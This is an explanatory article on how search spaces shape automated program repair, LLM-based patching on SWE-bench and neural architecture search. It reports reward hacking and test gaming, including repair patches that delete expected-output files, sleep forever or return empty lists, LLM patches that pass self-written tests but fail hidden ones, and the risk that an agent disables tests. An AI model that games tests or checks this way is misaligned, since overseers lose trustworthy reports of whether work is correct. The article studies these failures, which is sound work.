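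The constraint makes no legal answer less likely, because blocking a token only raises the probabilities of the tokens that remain. It therefore cannot lower the average score if illegal answers always count as failures. But 60 per cent of the output now consists of answers that the model almost never gave before, forced into legal form after a bad start. Generating freely and discarding illegal answers would give answers beginning with B 98 per cent of the time. The constraint also does worse than free text if a human reader would have accepted the illegal answers as correct in substance.

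A partial remedy is beam search, which carries several unfinished answers forward and keeps the most probable, but needs more computation as their number grows. Tuccio and colleagues instead trained the model to write well under the grammar, without labelled examples. On three tasks, with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the trained models beat ordinary constrained decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable legal token, by an average of 9.8 points. They matched or beat beam search on two of the tasks. The grammar did not change, so the better answers were already in the search space, but the models had not been finding them before this training.

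## Patch templates in automated program repair

Automated program repair also searches among programs, but it starts from one that already handles most inputs properly, so the encoding only has to describe a change to that program, called a patch. A generate-and-validate system takes the defective program and a test suite, a set of inputs with their expected outputs, in which at least one test fails because of the defect. The system generates candidate patches, runs each patched program on the tests, and accepts a patch if every test passes. An accepted patch is called plausible, but it is correct only if it removes the defect and keeps the intended behaviour on all untested inputs.

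### Repairs built from existing statements

GenProg, which Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced in 2009, evolves patches by genetic programming. Its genotype is a list of edits, each of which deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or swaps two statements. The fitness function counts the tests that the patched program passes. GenProg never writes a new statement or alters part of one, on the assumption that a large program already contains the code for most of its repairs. For example, a programmer who forgot to check for missing data in one function has probably written that check in another.

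Suppose a website should refuse files larger than 100 megabytes, but the programmer typed 10 in the check. The failing test uploads a 50-megabyte file, which the site should accept. If no test uploads a file over 100 megabytes, deleting the check makes every test pass, and the site then accepts files of any size. GenProg can delete the check, but it can make the correct patch, which changes 10 to 100, only if a statement with the right check exists somewhere in the program.

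### Patches that satisfied the tests and nothing else

Several exploits in the collection by Lehman and colleagues come from program repair. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. Forbidding empty output would not have been enough, since a list with one number is also in order. A test that the output contains every input number would have rejected both.

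In another experiment, the score measured the difference between a program's output and the ideal output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran. The scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score, although they were all still broken. In a third project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that used none because they slept forever.

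GenProg's restriction on edits prevented none of this. Deletions and copied statements can easily make a program skip code, and a program that handles files may already contain a file-deleting statement for GenProg to copy.

### Checking the patches by hand

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt et al., 2012) reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs, at about $8 each. For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded the published patches, rebuilt the programs and compared their outputs with the expected ones. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 failed at least one test they had supposedly passed. Only 18 of the 105 defects had a plausible patch.

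The error lay in the scripts that ran the tests. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which signals a normal finish, and ignored the image it produced. For PHP, a programming language, the test script was written in PHP and GenProg's test program ran it on the patched version, so a broken patch could affect its own test results. If the patched version crashed, the test program recorded a pass, because it looked only at the part of the exit status that a crash leaves at zero. GenProg had reportedly fixed 28 PHP defects, but only five had a plausible patch.

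Qi and colleagues then examined the plausible patches by hand, wrote a new test to expose each wrong one, and found correct GenProg patches for two defects. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion. Some removed a statement or block, and others inserted a return or exit so that the code after it never ran. Typically, only the failing test used the affected feature, and the patch eliminated the failure by removing the code for that feature.

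Some of these patches were harmful. The libtiff patches for one defect removed a badly written check for oversized numbers, which reopened a known security hole that let remote attackers run code. Other patches broke ordinary functions, such as decompression in gzip. In the web server lighttpd, though, a patch that deleted the response to an unknown setting at least let the server start.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality, to test how much GenProg's more elaborate edits contributed. Kali forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts a return, or deletes a statement. They compared it with GenProg and two related systems: RSRepair, which replaces GenProg's evolution with random search, and AE, which tries to skip patches equivalent to ones it has already tested.

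| System | Defects attempted | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

Kali matched the best of the earlier systems with fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per defect, compared with tens of thousands for those systems. It also searched the whole program, whereas a developer had to tell GenProg which file to patch. Kali found correct patches where the right repair was to remove code, as when the developers had deleted an if statement.

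Qi, Long and their co-author Martin Rinard belonged to a group building rival repair systems, so independent results matter here. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes an experiment on Defects4J, a collection of 357 real bugs in large Java programs. The researchers examined by hand 42 plausible patches from Nopol and Java versions of GenProg and Kali, and judged only eight to be undoubtedly correct.

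### What better tests revealed about the search space

Weak tests alone do not explain GenProg's incorrect patches, because better tests did not lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added their new tests, and repeated every GenProg run that had ended in an incorrect patch. The new runs produced 13 patches for two defects, all incorrect. After the researchers added two more tests to expose these, GenProg produced no patches.

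In the website example, a test that uploads a 200-megabyte file and expects a refusal rules out deleting the check. If the search space also excludes changing 10 to 100, the search has no patch left to return.

There is evidence that this was GenProg's situation. The search space of a later system, described below, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg's contained only three of those patches. GenProg's space might have contained different correct patches for the other 17 defects, but wider evidence on code reuse makes that less likely. Qi and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 changes that programmers made to six open-source programs, in which existing lines of code were enough to build only 3 to 17 per cent of the changes.

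A weak search is another possible cause. Most of the defects had only one failing test. With 100 tests, the defective program scores 99 and a plausible patch scores 100, so a patch that is halfway to the repair scores no higher than the original program. Evolution then has no intermediate scores to guide it and behaves like random search. RSRepair, which searches at random, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg.

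### Templates with a blank to fill

Fan Long and Rinard built SPR to search a richer space. As Long and Rinard, in *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis*, explain, it applies six kinds of patch template to the statements most likely to be at fault:

- tighten or loosen the condition of an if statement by adding "and P" or "or P";
- run a statement only if P is true;
- insert a return, break or jump that happens only if P is true;
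- insert a statement that initialises memory;
- replace a variable, a constant or a called function with another;
- copy a statement from elsewhere and make one such replacement in the copy.

P is a blank that SPR fills with a condition. In the website example, SPR could replace 10 with 100 if 100 appeared elsewhere in the same function.

Trying every possible condition in every template would take too long, so SPR first checks whether any condition could work. For example, SPR repaired a defect that made PHP crash when a program created a DatePeriod, an object that represents a series of dates, from an empty value. A programmer can create a DatePeriod from either three pieces of information or a single text string. PHP told the two apart by checking whether the string's length was above zero, so it mistook the empty value for the three-part form.

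1. It compared the runs of the tests and found a statement that the failing test always reached and the 6,974 passing tests rarely did. It then targeted the if statement that led there.
2. It changed the condition to "the length is not zero, or P" and ran the failing test repeatedly, supplying different yes and no answers each time the program asked for P. Changing the last answer from no to yes produced the correct output.
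3. It recorded the values of nearby variables whenever the program asked for P. The variable that holds the string's location in memory was never zero in the failing test and always zero in the passing ones, so SPR filled the blank with "the location is not zero".
4. It ran all the tests on the finished patch, and they passed.

The patch had the same effect as the PHP developer's patch. If no series of answers had worked in step 2, SPR would have discarded the template along with every condition that could have filled it. Long and Rinard estimate that this can cut the number of candidates to explore by a factor of a hundred.

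Of the 105 benchmark cases, 69 were classed as real defects and the other 36 as deliberate changes to what a program did. SPR's search space contained a correct patch for 19 of the 69 defects, and for 11 of these the first plausible patch it found was correct. GenProg had correctly patched one. But SPR found plausible patches for 38 defects, so for 27 of them the first was wrong. An earlier template system, PAR, can't be compared because its creators did not release its patches.

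### One correct patch among hundreds

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examines 16 versions of the search space that differ in how many suspect statements the system could change and how elaborate its conditions and replacements could be. For 45 of the 69 defects, none of the 16 spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one correct patch, and the largest number for any defect was four.

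Wrong patches that passed the tests were far more common than correct ones. Excluding PHP, 12-hour searches of the basic space found an average of about 285 plausible patches per defect, counting only defects where they found any. For PHP the average was about 22. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in the benchmark had.

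Suppose that one of 301 plausible patches is correct and that a system tries them in random order, stopping at the first that passes the tests. It has a 1 in 301 chance, or 0.3 per cent, of returning the correct one. If stronger tests reject 280 of the 300 wrong patches, the chance rises to 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent, so the system would still usually return a wrong patch. A developer willing to read ten patches would find the correct one 3.3 per cent of the time with the original tests and 47.6 per cent of the time with the stronger ones.

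### Choosing which patches to try first

SPR and Prophet, a later system by Long and Rinard that searches the same space, do much better than a search in blind order because they use information not in the tests. SPR follows a fixed, hand-written order. It tries patches that change only a condition before patches that insert a new check or replace a statement, and within each kind it starts with the statement most likely to be at fault.

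Prophet learns how to rank candidate patches from correct patches that developers wrote for other programs. It records features of each patch and the surrounding code, such as the role a variable plays in the original program and in the patch. Training sets the feature weights to make the developers' patches as probable as possible under the model. Prophet then scores every candidate by its features and tests the most probable first. The basic space contains correct patches for 19 defects, and Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for 15 of them.

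Patch order mattered most where the tests were weak. Long and Rinard calculated how many defects a developer would repair by reading up to ten plausible patches per defect and stopping at a correct one. Excluding PHP, the developer would repair five defects after reading 45 patches in Prophet's order, against an expected 2.1 defects after 76 patches in random order. For PHP, where thousands of tests had already removed most of the wrong patches, the developer would repair 11 defects with Prophet's order and an expected 10.4 with random order.

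### Larger spaces that yielded fewer repairs

Larger search spaces contained more correct patches, but the systems returned fewer correct ones. The table gives Prophet's results for the 24 defects that had a correct patch in at least one space. The last three columns break down the defects counted in the second column.

| Search space | Correct patch in the space | Correct patch found first | Wrong patch found first | No plausible patch in 12 hours |
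|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 statements | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 200 statements (basic) | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 statements, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 300 statements | 19 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| 2,000 statements, richer conditions and replacements | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The basic space allowed only conditions that tested whether a value equaled a constant. The richer conditions also allowed "less than", "greater than" and comparisons between two variables. At 200 statements, they added correct patches for no new defects but doubled the number of defects for which a wrong patch passed first. The largest space contained correct patches for five more defects than the basic one, but the search returned correct patches for nine fewer. SPR showed a similar decline, from 11 to 7.

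Seven of Prophet's losses in the largest space came from running out of time, which faster computers would reduce. In the other 11, a wrong patch came first, which extra computing power would not fix. A space can also be too small, as the row for 100 statements shows. The best size was already Long and Rinard's default, and they had used the benchmark before, so the best size could well differ for other programs.

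A system can also target one kind of defect and use more information about it. ClearView, which both studies discuss, watches a program run normally and learns rules that the program's data always obey. When an attack breaks a rule, ClearView generates patches that enforce it. In a test on ten security holes in the Firefox browser, it patched nine after trying at most three candidates for each. ClearView's narrow search space suited memory errors but would not help with the mistaken file limit. The later system Genesis instead focuses its search space by inferring templates from human patches.

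### The reply from GenProg's developers

GenProg's developers have largely accepted that plausible patches are often wrong. Le Goues co-authored a 2015 study that measured how often patches fail tests withheld from the repair system. *Repairing Programs with Semantic Code Search* (Ke, Stolee and colleagues), a presentation of later work she collaborated on, calls this the patch quality problem. GenProg's developers dispute how much of it to blame on the method. The title of a 2019 lecture by GenProg's four creators, *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), emphasizes the instructions people give the system.

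Some evidence favors GenProg. The libtiff developers had apparently written the scripts that ignored libtiff's output, so GenProg did not introduce this flaw. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of 33 studies, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that the 2015 study, unlike Qi's reruns, found that stronger tests were associated with better repairs. The 2015 study used small programs, where the search space may contain the answer more often. Some patches written by novice programmers also failed the withheld tests.

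Le Goues and her collaborators have also changed the encoding. In *SOSRepair*, Afzal, Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that automated repair often produces low-quality patches. Their system replaces whole regions of suspect code with fragments that behave similarly, because they hypothesize that larger units capture more of what the programmer intended.

Another defence is that a patch can be useful without being correct, if a person reviews it. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, note that Facebook and Bloomberg have used repair systems to make suggestions to developers. They ran a controlled study with 40 developers because little was known about the effect on debugging. Kali's results support the idea that incorrect patches can be useful. Kali produced only wrong patches for 24 defects, but it changed the same line as the human developer in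 13 of them and the same function in another five. Because Kali did this by deleting code, its results are better support for showing patches to people than for GenProg's more complicated search.

### Repair by language models

Systems based on language models can make almost any edit, including rewriting any line or adding new files, so their search space contains nearly every correct patch along with a vast number of wrong ones. They also rank candidate patches much better than Prophet does, because a model trained on large amounts of code assigns higher probability to patches that resemble what programmers write.

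SWE-bench is a set of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The repair system sees the report but not the developers' tests for their own solution, so many systems have a model write its own tests and use those to choose or improve a patch. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) measured how often a patch passed such a test but failed the developers' hidden tests, or broke something that had worked. They used 449 tasks and two models that newer ones have since replaced.

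With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the model-written test, but 50 of these (21.8 per cent) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0 per cent) failed. By comparison, GenProg had plausible patches for 18 defects but correct patches for only two of them. The standards differ, since Qi's team judged patches by hand and some patches that pass the hidden tests may still be wrong. Even so, the gap suggests that a wide search space is less harmful when the system is good at choosing where to search.

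Ahmed and colleagues then let the models revise their patches in response to the failing model-written tests, for up to 15 rounds. After revision, 22 more of Claude's patches passed these tests, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. The overall rate of such failures rose to 25.5 per cent for Claude and 35.9 per cent for GPT-4o. Claude solved only five more tasks on balance, because one of the other eight patches had been correct from the start and the revisions broke two patches that had been correct.

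One example came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its administration pages displayed stored data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks, instead of JSON, which uses double ones. The model-written test checked only one value. The revised patch converted values to JSON and displayed a blank whenever conversion failed. The hidden tests included a value that cannot be converted, which the page should have displayed unchanged.

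Hiding the model-written tests from the models and telling them only whether a patch had passed did not reliably help. Between 57 and 72 per cent of the patches that then passed were still wrong, though each figure is based on only 14 to 18 patches. When the models could see the developers' own tests instead, 5.8 per cent of Claude's passing patches and 11.3 per cent of GPT-4o's broke something else. An agent that can edit the whole project can also disable the tests, so some designers forbid it to edit them.

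Newer models still write unreliable tests. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected patches for 619 tasks and used the official tests to label 27,749 as correct and 54,830 as incorrect. They then had coding agents write tests without seeing the patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.57 per cent of the incorrect patches on average but accepted only 50.20 per cent of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests were more balanced, at 85.91 and 66.76 per cent. On the strictest measure, which required the tests to reproduce the problem and judge every patch for a task correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding on 9.21 per cent of tasks.

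The labels are also imperfect. In one task involving the web server Caddy, GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order of a list of addresses, which the official tests check, and required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests do not. The original report specified neither the order nor the error, so both choices were arguably valid.

Such tests are more useful when correct patches are common. If 34 of every 100 candidates were correct, as in the benchmark, tests with GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates would accept about 17 of the correct patches and at most 8 of the 66 wrong ones, so at least about two-thirds of the accepted patches would be correct. With one correct patch among 300 wrong ones, tests with the same error rates would reject the correct patch half the time and could accept as many as 34 wrong ones.

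Wu and colleagues point out that drawing many patches from a model relies more heavily on the tests, because each new patch may exploit a gap in them instead of fixing the bug. Suppose a model faces two tasks. On the easier one, each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of being correct and a 10 per cent chance of being wrong but still passing the tests. On the harder one, it never succeeds, but 5 per cent of its attempts pass anyway. With one attempt per task, about 23 per cent of the accepted patches are wrong on average. If the model makes up to 100 attempts per task and stops at the first that passes, the share rises to 58 per cent, because the harder task almost always ends in a wrong patch.

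## Neural architecture search and who deserves the credit

Comparison with random search had raised doubts about how much evolution contributed to GenProg's patches, and the same doubts arose about neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks. A network's architecture determines which operations it applies, in what order, and which later steps use each result. Training then sets the weights.

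*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides its subject into three parts: a search space, a search strategy that chooses which architectures to try, and a performance estimation strategy that predicts how good each one is. Papers usually report one accuracy figure for the final network, which depends on all three parts and on how the researchers trained the network. So a high figure may come from a clever search or from a space in which almost every network is good.

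### What a cell leaves to the search

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, noticed that successful hand-made image networks repeat small motifs. In their search space, called NASNet, every network is a stack of two kinds of cell. A normal cell keeps the height and width of the image data, and a reduction cell halves both. Within a network, cells of the same kind have the same structure but separate weights. The researchers chose the arrangement, number and width of the cells by hand.

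The search designs the two cells, each made of five blocks. For each block, it picks two earlier results, an operation to apply to each, and one of two ways to combine them. Zoph and colleagues took the thirteen operations from published networks. Eight are convolutions, which slide a small filter over the image. Four are pooling operations, which replace each patch with its average or maximum, and one passes the data on unchanged.

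The first block can take each input from two earlier results, and the fifth from six. A cell therefore has (2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6)² × 13¹⁰ × 2⁵ possible descriptions, or about 2 × 10¹⁸, and a pair of cells has about 5 × 10³⁶. Many of these describe the same network, since swapping the inputs of an addition changes nothing. The space is still enormous, but it contains no network whose early normal cells are wired differently from its late ones, and none with an operation outside the list.

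The first search of this space kept 500 graphics processors (GPUs) busy for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, reduced the cost of a search to about four GPU-days, with a similar but smaller space and a different search strategy:

1. Every connection in the cell applies all eight candidate operations at once and adds up the results, weighting operation o by exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α).
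2. The computer alternates between adjusting the network's ordinary weights to reduce its error on training images and adjusting the numbers α to reduce its error on other images.
3. At the end, each of the cell's four intermediate nodes keeps its two strongest connections, each with its strongest operation.

The search includes a "no connection" option that the final cell cannot use, which leaves seven possible operations for each input. There are 1, 3, 6 and 10 ways to choose the pairs of inputs for the four nodes, which gives 180 × 7⁸ possible cells, or about a billion. Pairing a normal cell with a reduction cell gives about 10¹⁸ networks, the order of magnitude that *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives for a small search space.

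### Random networks as a yardstick

Zoph and colleagues had reported that random search did only slightly worse than reinforcement learning in their space. They took this as a sign that the space was well constructed, and they called it their main contribution. Later researchers often compared their methods with a weak version of random search. Li and Talwalkar (2019) report in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that the ENAS paper compared its reinforcement-learning method with a single random network, and that the DARTS paper used 24 random networks for its image task.

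Li and Talwalkar ran random search in the DARTS search space with about as much computing time as DARTS used. One version used early stopping, which trains many random networks briefly, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats. The other used weight sharing, in which all candidates use a common set of weights, so the computer can score each one without training it separately. They tested both versions on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images.

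| Method | Average test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Random search, 24 networks (DARTS paper) | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping, over 700 networks | 3.03 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85 |
| DARTS, as published | 2.76 |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78 |

The stronger baselines removed much of the apparent advantage of DARTS. The 2.85% test error was the best of six runs, which averaged 2.92%, and Li and Talwalkar had compared their settings by test error, which tends to make results look better than they are. Compared with that average, the repeated DARTS run still classified about 14 more of the 10,000 images correctly. On a language task, random search with weight sharing slightly beat DARTS in one run and lost to it in another.

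They also checked twelve papers on new search methods published at leading conferences since 2018 and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used a weaker baseline. They ran each method ten times and compared the results with ten randomly drawn networks, without choosing the best of them. On CIFAR-10 the random networks averaged 96.48 per cent accuracy, against 96.62 for DARTS, 96.76 for ENAS, 96.86 for NAO and 95.99 for BayesNAS. On the language task, the random networks beat DARTS and NAO on average. Yu and colleagues conclude that the search policies are no better than random. This overstates their image results, because their own statistical tests found ENAS and NAO reliably better than random on CIFAR-10, though by less than half a percentage point.

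### How narrow the hand-made space is

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random networks from the method's own space, and trained both groups in the same way. They then calculated the relative improvement

RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r,

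where Acc_m is the average accuracy of the searched networks and Acc_r that of the random ones. Because the two groups share a space and a training recipe, RI measures only what the search adds. Of the 40 values, 13 were negative, and the largest was 2.87. Only one of the eight methods, PDARTS, beat the average random network on all five datasets.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 per cent, with an average of 97.03 and a standard deviation of 0.23. They then replaced the list of operations with a deliberately poor one, which included plain convolutions as large as 11 × 11 pixels. The accuracies of 56 random networks from this space were only 0.18 points lower. The good results therefore depended little on the particular operations and probably much more on the stacked-cell layout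 that people had designed.

The training recipe affected accuracy more than the search did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random networks under recipes ranging from plain to elaborate. The fullest recipe widened the network, randomly switched off paths in it, altered the training images in several ways, and trained for 1,500 passes through the data instead of 600. It raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points over the plain recipe, whereas the largest gain from any search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the full recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15 per cent, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time.

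Small differences in accuracy matter when errors are already rare. The best of the 214 networks made 18 per cent fewer mistakes than the average one, but some of that lead was luck. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 networks twice, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the images, accuracy shifted by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. Ranked by accuracy, the two sets of results had a Kendall's tau of 0.48, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 unrelated ones and −1 reversed ones. About a quarter of all pairs of networks therefore swapped places.

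### When searching does beat sampling

Yu and colleagues also tested the methods on NASBench-101, a space with more room for improvement. It is a published table of 423,624 small image networks with their measured accuracies, which average 90.93 per cent with a standard deviation of 5.84. The best network reaches 95.06 per cent. With this table, they could rerun the same search strategies using the measured accuracies instead of estimates from weight sharing.

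| Method | Scores from | Average accuracy over ten runs (%) | Best of ten runs (%) | Chance that the best run beats ten random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | Weight sharing | 91.83 | 92.54 | 7% |
| DARTS | Weight sharing | 92.21 | 93.02 | 24% |
| NAO | Weight sharing | 92.59 | 93.33 | 62% |
| ENAS | True accuracy | 93.54 | 94.04 | 90% |
| NAO | True accuracy | 93.08 | 94.11 | 92% |

ENAS almost always lost to ten random picks because its weight-sharing estimates ranked networks poorly. With correct scores, it usually beat them. Kendall's tau between the weight-sharing ranking and the true ranking was 0.195, which means that shared weights put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In a space of 32 language networks, tau was −0.004.

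Search strategies can help find better networks when the space contains both good and bad ones and the scores are accurate. They can also save computing time. Liu, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Neural Architecture Search*, started with simple cells, extended the promising ones, and trained a model to predict which extensions would do well. They report that their method evaluated as few as one-fifth as many networks as the reinforcement-learning method searching the same space, and used one-eighth of the total computing.

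The other part of the defence is that a search space in which almost any network works is itself a useful result. Zoph and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10, stacked more copies of the winning cell, and trained the larger network on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection. It reached 82.7 per cent accuracy, 1.2 points above the best published hand-designed network, with 28 per cent less computation. The transfer worked because cells in this search space do not depend on image size or network depth. The comparison does not show how much the winning cell contributed, because the team had also invented a training technique that significantly improved the results.

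Anyone who reuses such a space avoids the work of designing a network, even by picking one at random, but someone still has to design the space. Yang and colleagues ask why people put so much effort into building expert knowledge into a method meant to do without experts. Radosavovic and colleagues later made that effort more systematic with RegNet, which refines a whole design space instead of searching for a single network.

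### Searching from basic arithmetic

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove the expert knowledge. Their genotype is a program with three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict reads one example and writes an answer, and Learn receives the correct answer and can change the memory. The programs use 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, deliberately excluding derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Evolution starts from empty programs. Each cycle picks ten programs at random, copies the best, usually with a mutation, and deletes the oldest program in the population.

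Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Real and colleagues counted how often a random program beat a hand-designed reference. The rate was one in ten million for fitting a straight-line relationship and as low as one in a trillion for harder tasks, even though they allowed only the necessary operations and fixed each function at the right length. At the system's top speed of 10,000 programs per second on one processor core, random search would need about 17 minutes to find a program at the first rate and about three years at the second. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the straight-line task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. On nonlinear data, only evolution found solutions.

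The nonlinear data came from small "teacher" networks, so a neural network was certain to be a good answer. Evolution found a two-layer network and the code to train it, including backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change each weight to reduce the error. But the search could use only the operations that such networks need.

Real and colleagues then removed those aids, allowed 58 operations in both Predict and Learn, and used pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Each experiment ran on 10,000 processes, usually for five days, or 50,000 core-days. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on class pairs that the search had not used. The best program reached 84.06 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 pairs, against 82.22 for the two-layer network after tuning with the same amount of compute. It multiplied inputs together, rescaled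 its updates to a fixed size and accumulated its weights over training, all of which were known techniques.

A random network from the DARTS space gets about 97 per cent on all ten classes, where guessing scores 10 per cent. AutoML-Zero's best program got 84 per cent when choosing between two classes. The gap gives a rough idea of how much knowledge people had built into the DARTS cells. Every DARTS cell can use convolutions and batch normalisation, which rescales data across a group of examples, but AutoML-Zero's programs could express neither. They process one example at a time, which Real and colleagues chose for simplicity and list among the remaining biases.

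### Grammars and language models as designers

A context-free grammar can widen the search space without building networks from individual arithmetic operations. One rule might split a network into two consecutive stages, another might send the data through two parallel branches, and a third might turn a stage into a single operation. The grammar is hierarchical because stages can contain other stages, so the search can change the overall layout, which cell-based spaces fix.

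The grammar-based space einspace shows how much harder such a space is to search. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026) reports that searches of the original einspace consistently beat ResNets, a standard family of hand-designed image networks, only when they started from good existing architectures. The 2026 paper adapts the space to networks that predict the next item in a sequence. A search that started from only the grammar's first symbol approached the baselines on a set of sequence tests and matched them on a small collection of Shakespeare's text. It fell short on BabiStories, a harder text task, and starting from the architecture of the language model GPT-2 did not help there. The paper suggests that a more sophisticated search strategy might do better.

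In searches that use language models, much of the knowledge comes from the model's training data. *PhaseNAS* (2025) still restricts the model to predefined modules such as convolutional layers, which must fit together and stay within a computing limit. A small language model proposes varied designs until one scores well enough, and then a larger model refines the best of them.

In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model also helps build the space. It divides an architecture into 10 to 20 slots and lists 4 to 8 alternatives for each, which gives between about a million and 10¹⁸ combinations. The whole procedure may evaluate at most 160 architectures. An evolutionary search over the slots starts from the model's design, ten close variants of it and five random combinations. A control experiment starts from 16 random combinations instead.

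That control can show whether the evolutionary search and its starting point help, but not what the language model contributes, because the model also wrote the slots used in the random combinations. Measuring that would require a random sample from a space that people wrote, with the same budget and training recipe. Random sampling has largely settled the question for cell-based spaces, where the layout and the training recipe deserve most of the credit. Evolution deserves much more credit in AutoML-Zero, where random search fails. The question is still open for language models.

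The starting design can matter as much as the method when a search tries few candidates. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) started a search from each of four existing networks and evaluated 100 architectures each time. All four searches improved substantially on their starting networks, but the final result still depended on the starting network.

### Scores that mislead the search

To save time, the same experiment scored each candidate after a single pass through the training data, which gave misleading estimates for some networks. One of the starting networks used attention modules, which let each part of an image draw on information from other parts but learn slowly at first. Its descendants scored badly, and the best network the search found had lost all its attention modules. Someone who wanted the best network after full training might have wanted to keep them.

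Short training gave a similarly misleading ranking in DARTS, which runs its search four times, trains each resulting cell for 100 passes through the data, and picks the best. When Li and Talwalkar repeated this, the cell that led after 100 passes was the worst of the four after 600. *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (2020) cites evidence that short training ranks networks usefully if it is close enough to the final length, but training for that long saves less computation.

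Narrowing the search space limits how much accuracy a bad ranking can lose, without improving the ranking. In the DARTS space, the worst of the 214 random networks is only 1.4 points below the best. In NASBench-101, the average network is more than 4 points below the best, and some are far worse. But a narrow space also makes good networks harder to identify. The typical difference between two DARTS networks is not much larger than the difference from changing the random seed.

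AutoML-Zero produced a different kind of exploit. When the score used only one task, evolution wrote the teacher network's weights directly into the program, which then had nothing to learn. Forbidding constants would have prevented this, but the backpropagation program also needs a constant to set the size of its updates. Real and colleagues instead scored each program on up to 100 tasks with different weights, and evolution then found programs that learned the weights. In the wider search, a program could still set its learning rate with a formula that happened to give a good value on the search tasks but not on others, and people had to find and replace such lines by hand.

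Restricting the architectures cannot prevent a method from fitting its benchmark, because people also use benchmark results to choose the search space, the training recipe and the search settings. Most of the eight methods that Yang and colleagues tested had their settings tuned on CIFAR-10. Two of them, CNAS and NAO, beat the average random network on CIFAR-10, by 0.74 and 0.44 per cent, but did worse than the average random network on all four of the other datasets.

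## Robots that can be built

A neural network found by an architecture search runs on the same kind of computer that scored it, but a robot evolved in simulation may be impossible to build or may not move as the simulation predicted. An encoding that allows only real parts and connections ensures that someone can build the robot, but it guarantees much less about how the robot will move.

### Bodies that nobody had to build

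Karl Sims's 1994 creatures were made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that turned the joints. Lehman and colleagues recount that he scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and that they grew tall and fell over instead of walking. Some added a somersault that carried them further. When a tower topples, its centre moves about half the tower's height, so a 10-metre tower averages about half a metre per second, and one twice as tall averages twice as much. Sims prevented this by letting the creatures settle before he measured their speed. He could instead have limited height in the encoding. A one-metre limit would have reduced the speed from falling to only 5 centimetres per second, but it would also have ruled out long legs.

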